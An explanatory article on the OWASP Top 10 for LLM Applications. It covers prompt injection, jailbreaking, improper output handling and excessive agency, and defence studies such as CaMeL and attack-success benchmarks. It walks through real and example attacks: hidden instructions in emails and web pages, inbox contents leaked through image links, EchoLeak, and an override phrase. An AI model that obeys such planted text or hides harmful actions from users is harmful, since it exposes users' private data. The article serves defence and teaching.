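# The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and its ranking of prompt injection as the first risk

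## What is the OWASP list, and what does it mean by prompt injection?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of the most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Security practitioners write it together for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes it alongside other free guidance on secure software. Prompt injection has held first place in every edition since the list began in 2023.

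OWASP was already well known for an older list of the same kind, on the risks of web applications. The LLM list borrows its format: each entry describes a risk, sketches some attacks and recommends mitigations. None of this has legal force. But as Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) points out, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline anyway, so a definition in the list can end up in a procurement questionnaire or an audit finding. (Respan sells security testing for AI agents, and its guide is partly an advertisement.)

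### How outside text becomes an instruction

An LLM application, such as a customer service chatbot or an assistant that summarizes email, is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the response. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how these applications are usually built. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language about how the model should handle users' input. When a user types something, the application adds it to the system prompt and sends both to the model as a single command.

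Most useful applications give the model more than instructions and a question. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a system prompt telling it to answer questions about orders and never to reveal another customer's details. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the application looks up the order, perhaps fetches the courier's web page too, and passes everything to the model with the question. The context window is everything the model processes at once, including developer instructions, user input, retrieved documents and tool results. The model receives it as one long run of tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs process. The developer can label the pieces, but the labels are only hints. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the company behind the Brave browser, calls the problem architectural, because trusted instructions and untrusted data share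 a flat context window and no mechanism enforces a reliable boundary between them.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. According to Respan, OWASP acknowledges in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that LLMs have no clean equivalent.

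Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. It is called direct injection when the user types that input. OWASP's *LLM01*, the 2023 version of the entry, describes an attacker who tells a support chatbot to "forget all previous instructions" and then instructs it to query private data stores and send emails. How much the attacker can do depends on what the chatbot can access.

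Indirect injection arrives in outside content that the model reads, such as a web page, file or email. In another of OWASP's 2023 examples, a user asks an LLM to summarize a web page containing text that instructs the model to ignore the request and insert an image instead. The model complies, using an image address that contains a summary of the user's conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the summary of the private conversation, to whoever runs the server. The user may not notice. The malicious text can also be invisible to people. When Brave's researchers tested Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents browse the web, they hid instructions in invisible text on a page they controlled and asked the agent to summarize the page.

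A direct attacker needs access to the application and normally works through their own account. An indirect attacker only has to put text where the model will read it while working for another user, when it has access to that user's data.

### Where the list came from

The project began with a draft by ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson, a software executive, was collecting papers and blog posts on LLM security and summarizing them with ChatGPT. In "The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security, Wilson recalls giving ChatGPT a few examples from the web list and asking for a top ten for LLMs in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams was encouraging.

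Contributors then drafted entries and voted on which risks to include and how to rank them. Until 2026, the community's vote alone decided each edition's ranking. In 2026, OWASP gave recorded incidents a quarter of the weight.

The project has since grown large and acquired some commercial ties. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) reported more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn and 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, and welcomed the security companies F5 and WitnessAI as sponsors. Wilson is now chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, contributes to the list. So some of the people who rank the risks also make a living protecting against them. This doesn't disqualify them, since they are often the people who see the attacks, but it is a reason for some caution about a list that rests mostly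 on votes.

OWASP released version 1.0 on August 1, 2023, and version 1.1 on October 16. The edition labelled 2025 came out on November 18, 2024. Sources differ by a day on the current edition's release date. OWASP (2026) dates its resource page August 3, 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives August 4. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, traced the discrepancy to the document's cover, which showed August 4. Eric also found that on August 12 OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, so anyone who checked only there would have cited a superseded ranking.

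The positions of prompt injection and the two entries most closely tied to it have changed as follows:

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Improper output handling ("insecure output handling" in 2023) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Improper output handling means passing model output to other software without checking it. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Excessive agency has risen in the list and output handling has fallen, but their ranks aren't fully comparable across editions because the categories changed. In 2025 OWASP dropped a separate 2023 entry on insecure plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other services) and, according to Respan, split its contents between excessive agency and the entry on supply chains. Excessive agency, now third, is therefore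 a broader category than it was when it ranked eighth. A rank shows only how a risk compares with the other nine, so an entry can fall even as its scope grows. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security testing company, notes that this happened to output handling in the edition in which it fell to last place.

The reshuffles also make the identifiers easy to misread. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and it now means unbounded consumption, where users or attackers run up uncontrolled computing costs. Only LLM01 has referred to the same risk in all three lists.

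In December 2025 OWASP announced a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers agents, or models that choose and call tools over several steps. The LLM list still covers risks that arise when the model is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers those that arise when the model can act, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Many real incidents are on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises reading both.

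### How the first entry changed

OWASP's 2023 definition of prompt injection required an attacker, who used crafted inputs to manipulate the model into carrying out their intentions. OWASP explained that this was possible because LLMs "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other," and so concluded that there was no fool-proof prevention within the model itself.

The next edition's definition no longer requires an attacker. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the vulnerability occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways." That includes accidents, and OWASP gives an example. A company puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who is unaware of it uses an LLM to polish a resume and sets off the detector. The phrase "user prompts" is an odd choice, since in indirect injection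 the user's prompt is harmless and the text that alters the model's behavior comes from somewhere else. OWASP does cover that case a few paragraphs later.

The 2025 entry also added several kinds of attack. An attacker can hide instructions in an image that accompanies harmless text, or split a prompt across different parts of a resume so that it takes effect only when the model combines them. An attacker can also write the prompt in another language, in emojis or in Base64 (a way of encoding data as ordinary characters) to try to get past a filter. The entry also includes strings of apparently meaningless characters, which can push a model past its safety measures.

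OWASP also changed its explanation of the cause. In the 2025 text, it attributes the problem to the "stochastic influence at the heart of the way models work" and says it is unclear whether fool-proof prevention exists. Stochastic means random, and LLMs do usually choose each next token partly by chance. But this seems a worse explanation than the one it replaced. A model that always gave the same answer to the same input could still follow an instruction hidden in a web page, and would do so every time. Randomness helps explain why a defense that worked on one attempt may fail on the next, which makes testing harder, but not why a sentence on a stranger's web page should have any authority over the model.

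Respan and Eric both report that the 2026 entry returns to OWASP's first explanation, that models don't distinguish between instructions and data. The definition is also simpler. In Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, prompt injection is input that alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend. The test is now the developer's intention, and it no longer matters who supplied the input or whether they meant harm. But this definition is broad. Read literally, it covers many odd replies that no security team would call an incident, and two people classifying the same case could reasonably disagree.

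OWASP's 2025 list already included cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in something other than text, and gave an image as its example. Respan and Invicti both present these attacks as new in 2026. The 2026 edition extends the point to audio and video, and lists other routes for injection, including tool output and the model's own intermediate reasoning.

Persistent memory is a more substantial addition. In a simple chatbot, an injection lasts about as long as the conversation. But many applications now let the model save notes for later, or add to a store of documents that it searches. If an injected instruction gets in, every later session that reads from that store is exposed, long after the original web page or email has gone. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found while studying Claude Code,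 Anthropic's programming assistant. It could turn a routine developer workflow into persistent prompt injection.

The 2026 text also has much more about agents. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes the OWASP text's description of "trusted-surface indirect injection." An outsider plants text in a channel that requires few privileges but is trusted inside the organization, such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. An employee's model later reads the text and acts on it with the employee's credentials. It might copy out code repositories or dump a database, "actions the attacker could not perform directly." By contrast, the typical victim in OWASP's 2023 examples was someone summarizing a web page or a resume.

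### Is jailbreaking the same thing?

Jailbreaking means getting a model to disregard its safety rules, for example by wrapping a request for a dangerous recipe in a piece of fiction. OWASP has repeatedly changed its description of how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. In 2023 it treated jailbreaking and direct injection as the same thing. In 2025 it defined jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to abandon its safety protocols entirely. According to Respan, the 2026 edition classifies it more specifically as a subset of direct injection.

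Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection," thinks it should be kept distinct from jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained in a March 5 blog post that people kept using his term to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the developer, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. His test is that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection." He named prompt injection after SQL injection, which works by the same kind of joining.

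Willison and OWASP disagree because he classifies attacks by how the text reached the model, while OWASP classifies them by what the model then does. If someone using a model with no developer's prompt talks it into giving a forbidden recipe, Willison calls this only jailbreaking, whereas OWASP's scheme also counts it as prompt injection. Willison and OWASP agree that it is prompt injection when a web page gets an email assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. This doesn't have to involve jailbreaking, because forwarding email is an ordinary thing for an email assistant to do.

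Sander Schulhoff of Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use LLMs, used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, much as OWASP does now. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes giving up that view after a discussion on X that included Willison.

The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking determines who has to fix the problem. Resistance to jailbreaking comes mostly from the model's training, which the company that made the model controls. OWASP's 2025 entry acknowledges that preventing jailbreaks effectively takes ongoing updates to training and safety mechanisms. A firm that builds an application on somebody else's model can't make those updates, but it can decide what the model reads and what it can act on. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* makes the same distinction and blames confusion between the two for several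 breaches in 2025, though Promptfoo sells tools for testing LLM applications and has an interest in that diagnosis.

Willison's narrower definition seems more useful to the list's intended readers than OWASP's broad category, although a single entry is easier to remember and a direct attack often combines jailbreaking with prompt injection. A team that thinks the first entry is about jailbreaking will probably choose a model that is good at refusing dangerous requests, test it with known jailbreaks and assume it has dealt with the risk. Its email assistant could pass all those tests and still forward a user's mailbox on an attacker's instructions, because the tests don't include requests that would be harmless if they came from the right person.

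## How do output handling and excessive agency turn an injected instruction into harm?

A successful prompt injection directly changes only what a model writes, because even a request to use a tool is just text until the application carries it out. If a hostile web page makes a chatbot write something silly and the user ignores it, little harm is done. Serious harm usually requires a second weakness, in the application around the model. Either other software uses the model's output without checking it, which OWASP covers under improper output handling, or the developer has given the model the power to do something damaging, which OWASP covers under excessive agency.

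### Software that trusts the output

Whoever controls a model's input has some control over its output, so an application that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever receives it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is based on this reasoning. With indirect injection, that person may be a stranger who wrote a web page that the model reads.

The resulting flaws are mostly old ones. Output sent to a browser can allow cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as though it came from a site that person trusts. In OWASP's scenario, a web application displays a model's text without cleaning it. An attacker's prompt makes the model return JavaScript, and the victim's browser runs it. Output sent to a database can allow SQL injection. If the output goes to a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or to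 a function that executes text as code, the attacker may be able to run commands on the company's server. OWASP also mentions file paths, where a model's output can lead the application to open files it shouldn't, and email templates, which can carry phishing.

OWASP's main advice is to treat the model like any other user, whose input the application has to check. The right check depends on where the model's output goes. For a web page, the application encodes characters such as angle brackets, so the browser displays a script instead of running it. For a database, OWASP recommends parameterized queries.

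OWASP's recommendation to use parameterized queries doesn't fit one of its own examples very well. In that example, a chat feature lets people query a database in ordinary language, a user asks it to delete every table, and the application runs the query the model wrote. Parameterized queries help only when the developer writes the command, but here the model writes it, and a command to delete every table is valid SQL. Some rule has to stop this user from deleting tables, and the most reliable place for it is probably the database account's permissions.

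According to Invicti, the entry in the 2026 edition now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch links in the model's output, which can leak data. It also covers terminals and code editors that interpret ANSI escape sequences, which are control characters that change the display instead of appearing on it. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, notes that these sequences can harmlessly change the color of text, but can also move the cursor, clear the screen and create fake prompts. In some terminals they can execute code.

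Many programming assistants run in a terminal, so a model that reads a poisoned file could print control codes that erase a warning and put a harmless question in its place. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, explored such attacks after the researcher Leon Derczynski described how LLMs can output these codes.

### Models that can do too much

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the vulnerability as whatever allows a model's unexpected output to cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction." The trigger can be prompt injection, a badly written but innocent prompt, or a model that performs poorly, so an assistant that can delete files is dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

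OWASP gives three root causes of excessive agency. One is excessive functionality, which means that the model's tools can do things the task doesn't require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository, but chooses a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. The same problem arises when a developer tries out a tool, replaces it and forgets to disconnect it.

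An extension has excessive permissions when other systems allow it to do more than its task requires. OWASP describes an extension that only needs to read data but logs in to the database with an account that can also update, insert and delete records. In another example, an extension meant to fetch one user's documents uses a privileged account with access to everyone's files. The extension may have no function for browsing other people's files, but if someone gets it to request one, the document store will return it.

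Excessive autonomy means the application carries out high-impact actions without independent approval. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Infosecurity Magazine gives the same three causes in its account of the 2026 edition. Steve Wilson's remedies match them fairly well. According to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), Wilson wants read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. His other remedy is a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and the systems it reaches. Similarly, OWASP's 2025 entry requires those systems, rather than the model, to decide whether to allow an action.

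OWASP distinguishes excessive agency from output handling, which it describes as "concerned with insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs." So output handling is about whether the application checks what the model returns, and excessive agency is about what the model is able to do. Suppose a model meant only to summarize files outputs a request to delete one. The request may name a real file and pass every format check, so the mistake lies in having given the model a delete function.

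Output handling and excessive agency overlap in practice. In one of OWASP's scenarios for output handling, a chatbot passes its responses to an extension that also has administrative functions. An unchecked response makes the extension shut down for maintenance. Checking the output would have prevented this, but so would removing the administrative functions. The two entries seem to describe different places to fix a failure more than different kinds of failure. This matters little to a developer, who can fix both, but it makes incidents harder to count by entry.

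### The mail assistant, step by step

OWASP's most detailed example of excessive agency is a personal assistant that summarizes incoming email. The assistant needs to read messages, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address.

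| Step in the attack | Root cause it relies on | Change that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the hostile email | None, since reading mail is its job | None of OWASP's three |
| It searches the inbox for sensitive information | None, if the task requires access to the whole inbox | None of OWASP's three |
| It calls the plugin's send function | Excessive functionality | A plugin that can only read mail |
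| The mail service accepts the outgoing message | Excessive permissions | A login that allows only reading |
| The message leaves without the user seeing it | Excessive autonomy | The user reviews each message and presses "send" |

The attack needs all three root causes to get the mail out, so removing any one of them defeats it (assuming, in the last case, that the user notices). Removing more than one is still useful, because the read-only login will block the attack even if a colleague later replaces the plugin with one that can send mail. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send messages, but says this would only reduce the damage.

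None of the three changes prevents the injection. The model still reads the hostile email and may still follow its instructions to collect bank statements and medical letters, but it has no way to send them. OWASP doesn't propose a change to the search step, but limiting the assistant's access to old mail could reduce what an attacker can steal. An assistant that only summarizes new mail may not need access to ten years of old messages.

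### Leaking data through the output alone

A model doesn't need a send function to leak data. In one of OWASP's 2025 scenarios for output handling, a user asks a model to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive content from the conversation, encode it and send it to the attacker's server. OWASP doesn't explain how the model sends it, but its 2023 example with the image address shows how a model can do this without any tools.

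Many chat programs display Markdown, a notation that can embed an image by its web address. If the model writes an image link with the conversation in its address, the chat program sends the conversation to the server at that address when it tries to load the image. This happens even if the image doesn't exist and the user doesn't click on anything.

The application can prevent this by refusing to load images from unknown sites. Web applications normally use a content security policy for this, which limits where the browser can load material from. OWASP recommends a strict policy, mainly to protect against cross-site scripting.

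The policy does have to be strict. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one untrusted email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's content security policy allowed Markdown images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and saves data that arrives as part of a web address, so the attacker didn't need a server. Superhuman treated the flaw as a high-priority incident and fixed it.

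The hostile email was prompt injection. The image link was improper output handling, and so was the loose policy that let the browser load it. The result was sensitive information disclosure, the second entry in OWASP's list. Excessive agency is harder to find here. The assistant had access to a lot of mail, but it needed to read recent mail in order to summarize it, and the data left through an image link instead of a sent message. OWASP recommends three changes for its own example of a mail assistant, which are to make it read-only, restrict its login and require the user to approve every outgoing email. With all three in place, this assistant would still have leaked the inbox. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a good reason not to neglect output handling just because OWASP now ranks it last.

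### Where the agentic list takes over

Excessive agency fits a little oddly in a list that treats the model as a component, because a model that sends email and deletes files is already acting. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition is the first to explicitly separate the model as a component from the model as an actor, and its entry on excessive agency refers readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for the second case. In OWASP's statement accompanying the new edition, Wilson described AI as moving from models that generate content to agents that can act autonomously.

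The case for a separate list is that agents fail over several steps. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the LLM list treats the model as something that receives input and produces output. This works well enough for an application that calls a model once, because the developer can trace where the output goes and check it before it gets there. But an agent feeds the results of one step into the next, so an injected sentence in the first document it reads can change its plan. Every later step then follows the altered plan, even if each tool call looks reasonable by itself.

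OWASP (2025) released the agentic list after more than a year of work, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The list deals with injection mainly under its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), which Rebholz (2025) introduces in *Breakdown of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as "our good ol' friend Prompt Injection." Aikido, a security company, summarizes the entry as an attacker using malicious text to change an agent's objectives or how it reaches decisions. The text might be in an email, a PDF, a meeting invitation or a web page.

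At least in these summaries, goal hijacking is narrower than prompt injection in that it requires an attacker, while OWASP's current definition of prompt injection also includes accidents. The agentic list also has separate entries for some of the consequences. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools, for example through manipulated prompts, and ASI06 as the poisoning of an agent's memory or context. By these definitions, the mail assistant's goal is hijacked when it starts looking for secrets, and it misuses a tool when it forwards them.

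The boundary between the LLM list and the agentic list is open to question. OWASP's test for an actor is whether the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences. The mail assistant has at least tools and downstream consequences, and OWASP calls it an agent, yet it was the main example in the LLM list's 2025 entry. Aikido also reports that the agentic list introduces a principle of "least agency," or giving agents only as much autonomy as they need for safe, bounded tasks, which is very close to the LLM list's advice on excessive autonomy.

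The overlap also affects how people label real cases. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. *OWASP ASI01*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey, presents it as an example of goal hijacking. An attacker sent a single email containing hidden instructions. The recipient never opened it, but Copilot found it during a routine search and followed the instructions. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and Microsoft patched it in June 2025.

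In a round-up of incidents from that spring, OWASP (2025) classified the same flaw under "LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection" and an LLM09 entry on overreliance. But no edition of the list has had a separate entry for indirect injection, and in the edition current at the time, LLM02 was sensitive information disclosure and LLM09 was misinformation. By the third quarter of 2026, OWASP was matching each incident in its round-ups to both the LLM list and the agentic one.

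## Do the mitigations that OWASP recommends work?

OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection lists seven measures. Some are meant to prevent attacks from succeeding, others limit what the model can do if one succeeds, and the last is testing. The table lists them in OWASP's order, with the position of the nearest equivalent in the 2023 entry.

| 2025 | Measure | Main purpose | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
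| 1 | Tell the model in the system prompt to keep to its role and ignore attempts to change its instructions | Stop the attack | Not listed |
| 2 | Specify an output format and check it with ordinary code | Limit the result | Not listed |
| 3 | Filter inputs and outputs | Stop the attack | Not listed |
| 4 | Give the application the least privilege it needs | Limit the result | 1 |
| 5 | Require human approval for high-risk actions | Limit the result | 2 |
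| 6 | Separate and label outside content | Stop the attack | 3 |
| 7 | Simulate attacks | Testing | Not listed |

The sorting is approximate, since a filter on the model's output can also stop a leak after an attack has succeeded.

In 2023 OWASP put privilege control first and human approval second, and both can work even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. In 2025 it put instructions to the model first and privilege control fourth. OWASP doesn't say the order reflects importance, but a developer short of time will probably start at the top, and adding a paragraph to the system prompt is also the easiest item on the list.

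The 2026 edition changes direction again. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leads' core recommendation is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone manipulates the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP wants developers to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. This is close to where the list started in 2023, although some coverage presents it as new.

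### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Parameterized queries largely solved SQL injection, and the case for the 2026 advice depends on the claim that nothing can do the same for prompt injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this argument in the Centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

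The fix works for SQL because a database engine processes commands and data differently. A language model processes everything in its context window the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can label outside text, scan it for attacks or train a model to favor their instructions, but David C points out that all of these try to add a distinction between commands and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

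David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy." In a confused deputy attack, someone gets a more privileged program to do something they lack the authority to do. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C doubts that anyone can fix it in an LLM, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

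The people behind the list used to be more hopeful. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. David C worries that prompt injection will repeat part of SQL injection's history. Developers built SQL into many websites before protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

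All this is a good reason to distrust any product that promises to prevent prompt injection completely. Finding out how often an attack will fool a particular model still requires measurement.

### How well do models resist?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses, including versions of the three OWASP measures that try to stop the attack. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought earlier evaluations had been too easy. Most had used a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defense and keep changing the attack until something works. So the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, the majority of which had near-zero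 attack success rates in their original evaluations.

The defenses did far worse against adapted attacks than against fixed ones. Spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, had attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks. Against adapted attacks, both failed more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters in the study failed more than 90% of the time, and the best, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

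These figures are for a strong attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, in the automated tests of the filters, saw the filter's confidence score after each try. Few people attacking a company's email assistant would get that feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attacks, but found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

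The study also affects how a team should carry out OWASP's seventh measure. If a team tests its application against a list of known injections and none succeeds, it learns little about how the application would hold up against an attacker who adapts. It is more informative to treat the model as an untrusted user and check whether the access controls hold, as OWASP's 2025 entry suggests. The tester can then assume that a successful injection exists instead of having to find one.

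A single attempt at prompt injection is much less likely to succeed than a persistent attacker is to get through eventually. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and concealed it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone may have been higher. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the results, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as Gray Swan, an AI security company.

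AI companies also publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but did worse against indirect injection, where attacks arrive through tools and outside content. The weakness to indirect injection is more worrying because strangers can plant text in those sources. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports that Anthropic's later models have also improved on indirect injection.

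The lowest recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injection scenarios, ten times each. With no extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. With auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

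Anthropic paid for this comparison and used it to promote a change to its product. Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the newer models or auto mode. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, this was a fairly easy test. The low rates are probably real progress, but they don't show how the same models would do against an attacker who had studied them.

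### Why a low rate may not be low enough

An attacker can usually try again, and sending a thousand emails costs very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.09%, that chance is about 9% after 100 attempts and 59% after 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that older model, which a single strong attack fooled 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts that an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overstates the danger, apparently because some combinations of attack and target keep failing however often the attacker tries. But a 63% success rate within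 100 attempts is still a serious problem, and one that is hard to see from the 4.7% figure alone.

Readers of system cards often can't make this comparison. When VentureBeat compared four AI companies' documents in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate rose over repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

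When attacks rarely succeed, defenders may be able to spot the failed attempts. David C recommends logging the application's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls could reveal the attack early.

### Limits outside the model

A limit enforced outside the model works the same way however persuasive the injected text is. If a mail assistant's login allows only reading, the mail service will reject every attempt to send a message.

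Output checks are useful but narrower. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Ordinary code can require the output to be a number from one to ten, which would keep the model from returning somebody's personal data. But the check would still accept a ten that the model gave because of the hidden text.

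David C repeats a rule for permissions from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools that its owner would give a stranger. This is simple and safe, but it rules out much of what people want from an assistant, such as reading a message and acting on it with the user's access.

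CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to keep more of that usefulness. It develops Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and send a summary to an employee. A privileged model sees the request but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the result. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against security policies.

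An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. The policies guard against a different danger, in which planted text changes the data inside a legitimate step, such as the recipient's address.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

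The remaining 0.2% understates the weakness they found. In one demonstration, a user asked a chain of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. So CaMeL's guarantee holds only while the system keeps track of which text to trust.

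Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. However, the agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks. This loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

More capable models won't remove every limitation of this design, because the privileged model has to plan before the untrusted data is read, and that data can only select among steps already in the plan. The design can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", since the steps are in the email, and this kind of request also gives a stranger the most control.

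### Do people check what they approve?

OWASP recommends human approval as a last safeguard when an agent needs a dangerous function. The best available data on it, from Anthropic's post on auto mode, are discouraging. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests, though most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who were told only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

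The testers also got worse over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic had a reason to publish this, since auto mode replaces most manual approvals and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. This could explain a low rate overall, but fatigue seems a better explanation for the decline over a session.

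Many Claude Code users skip at least some approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

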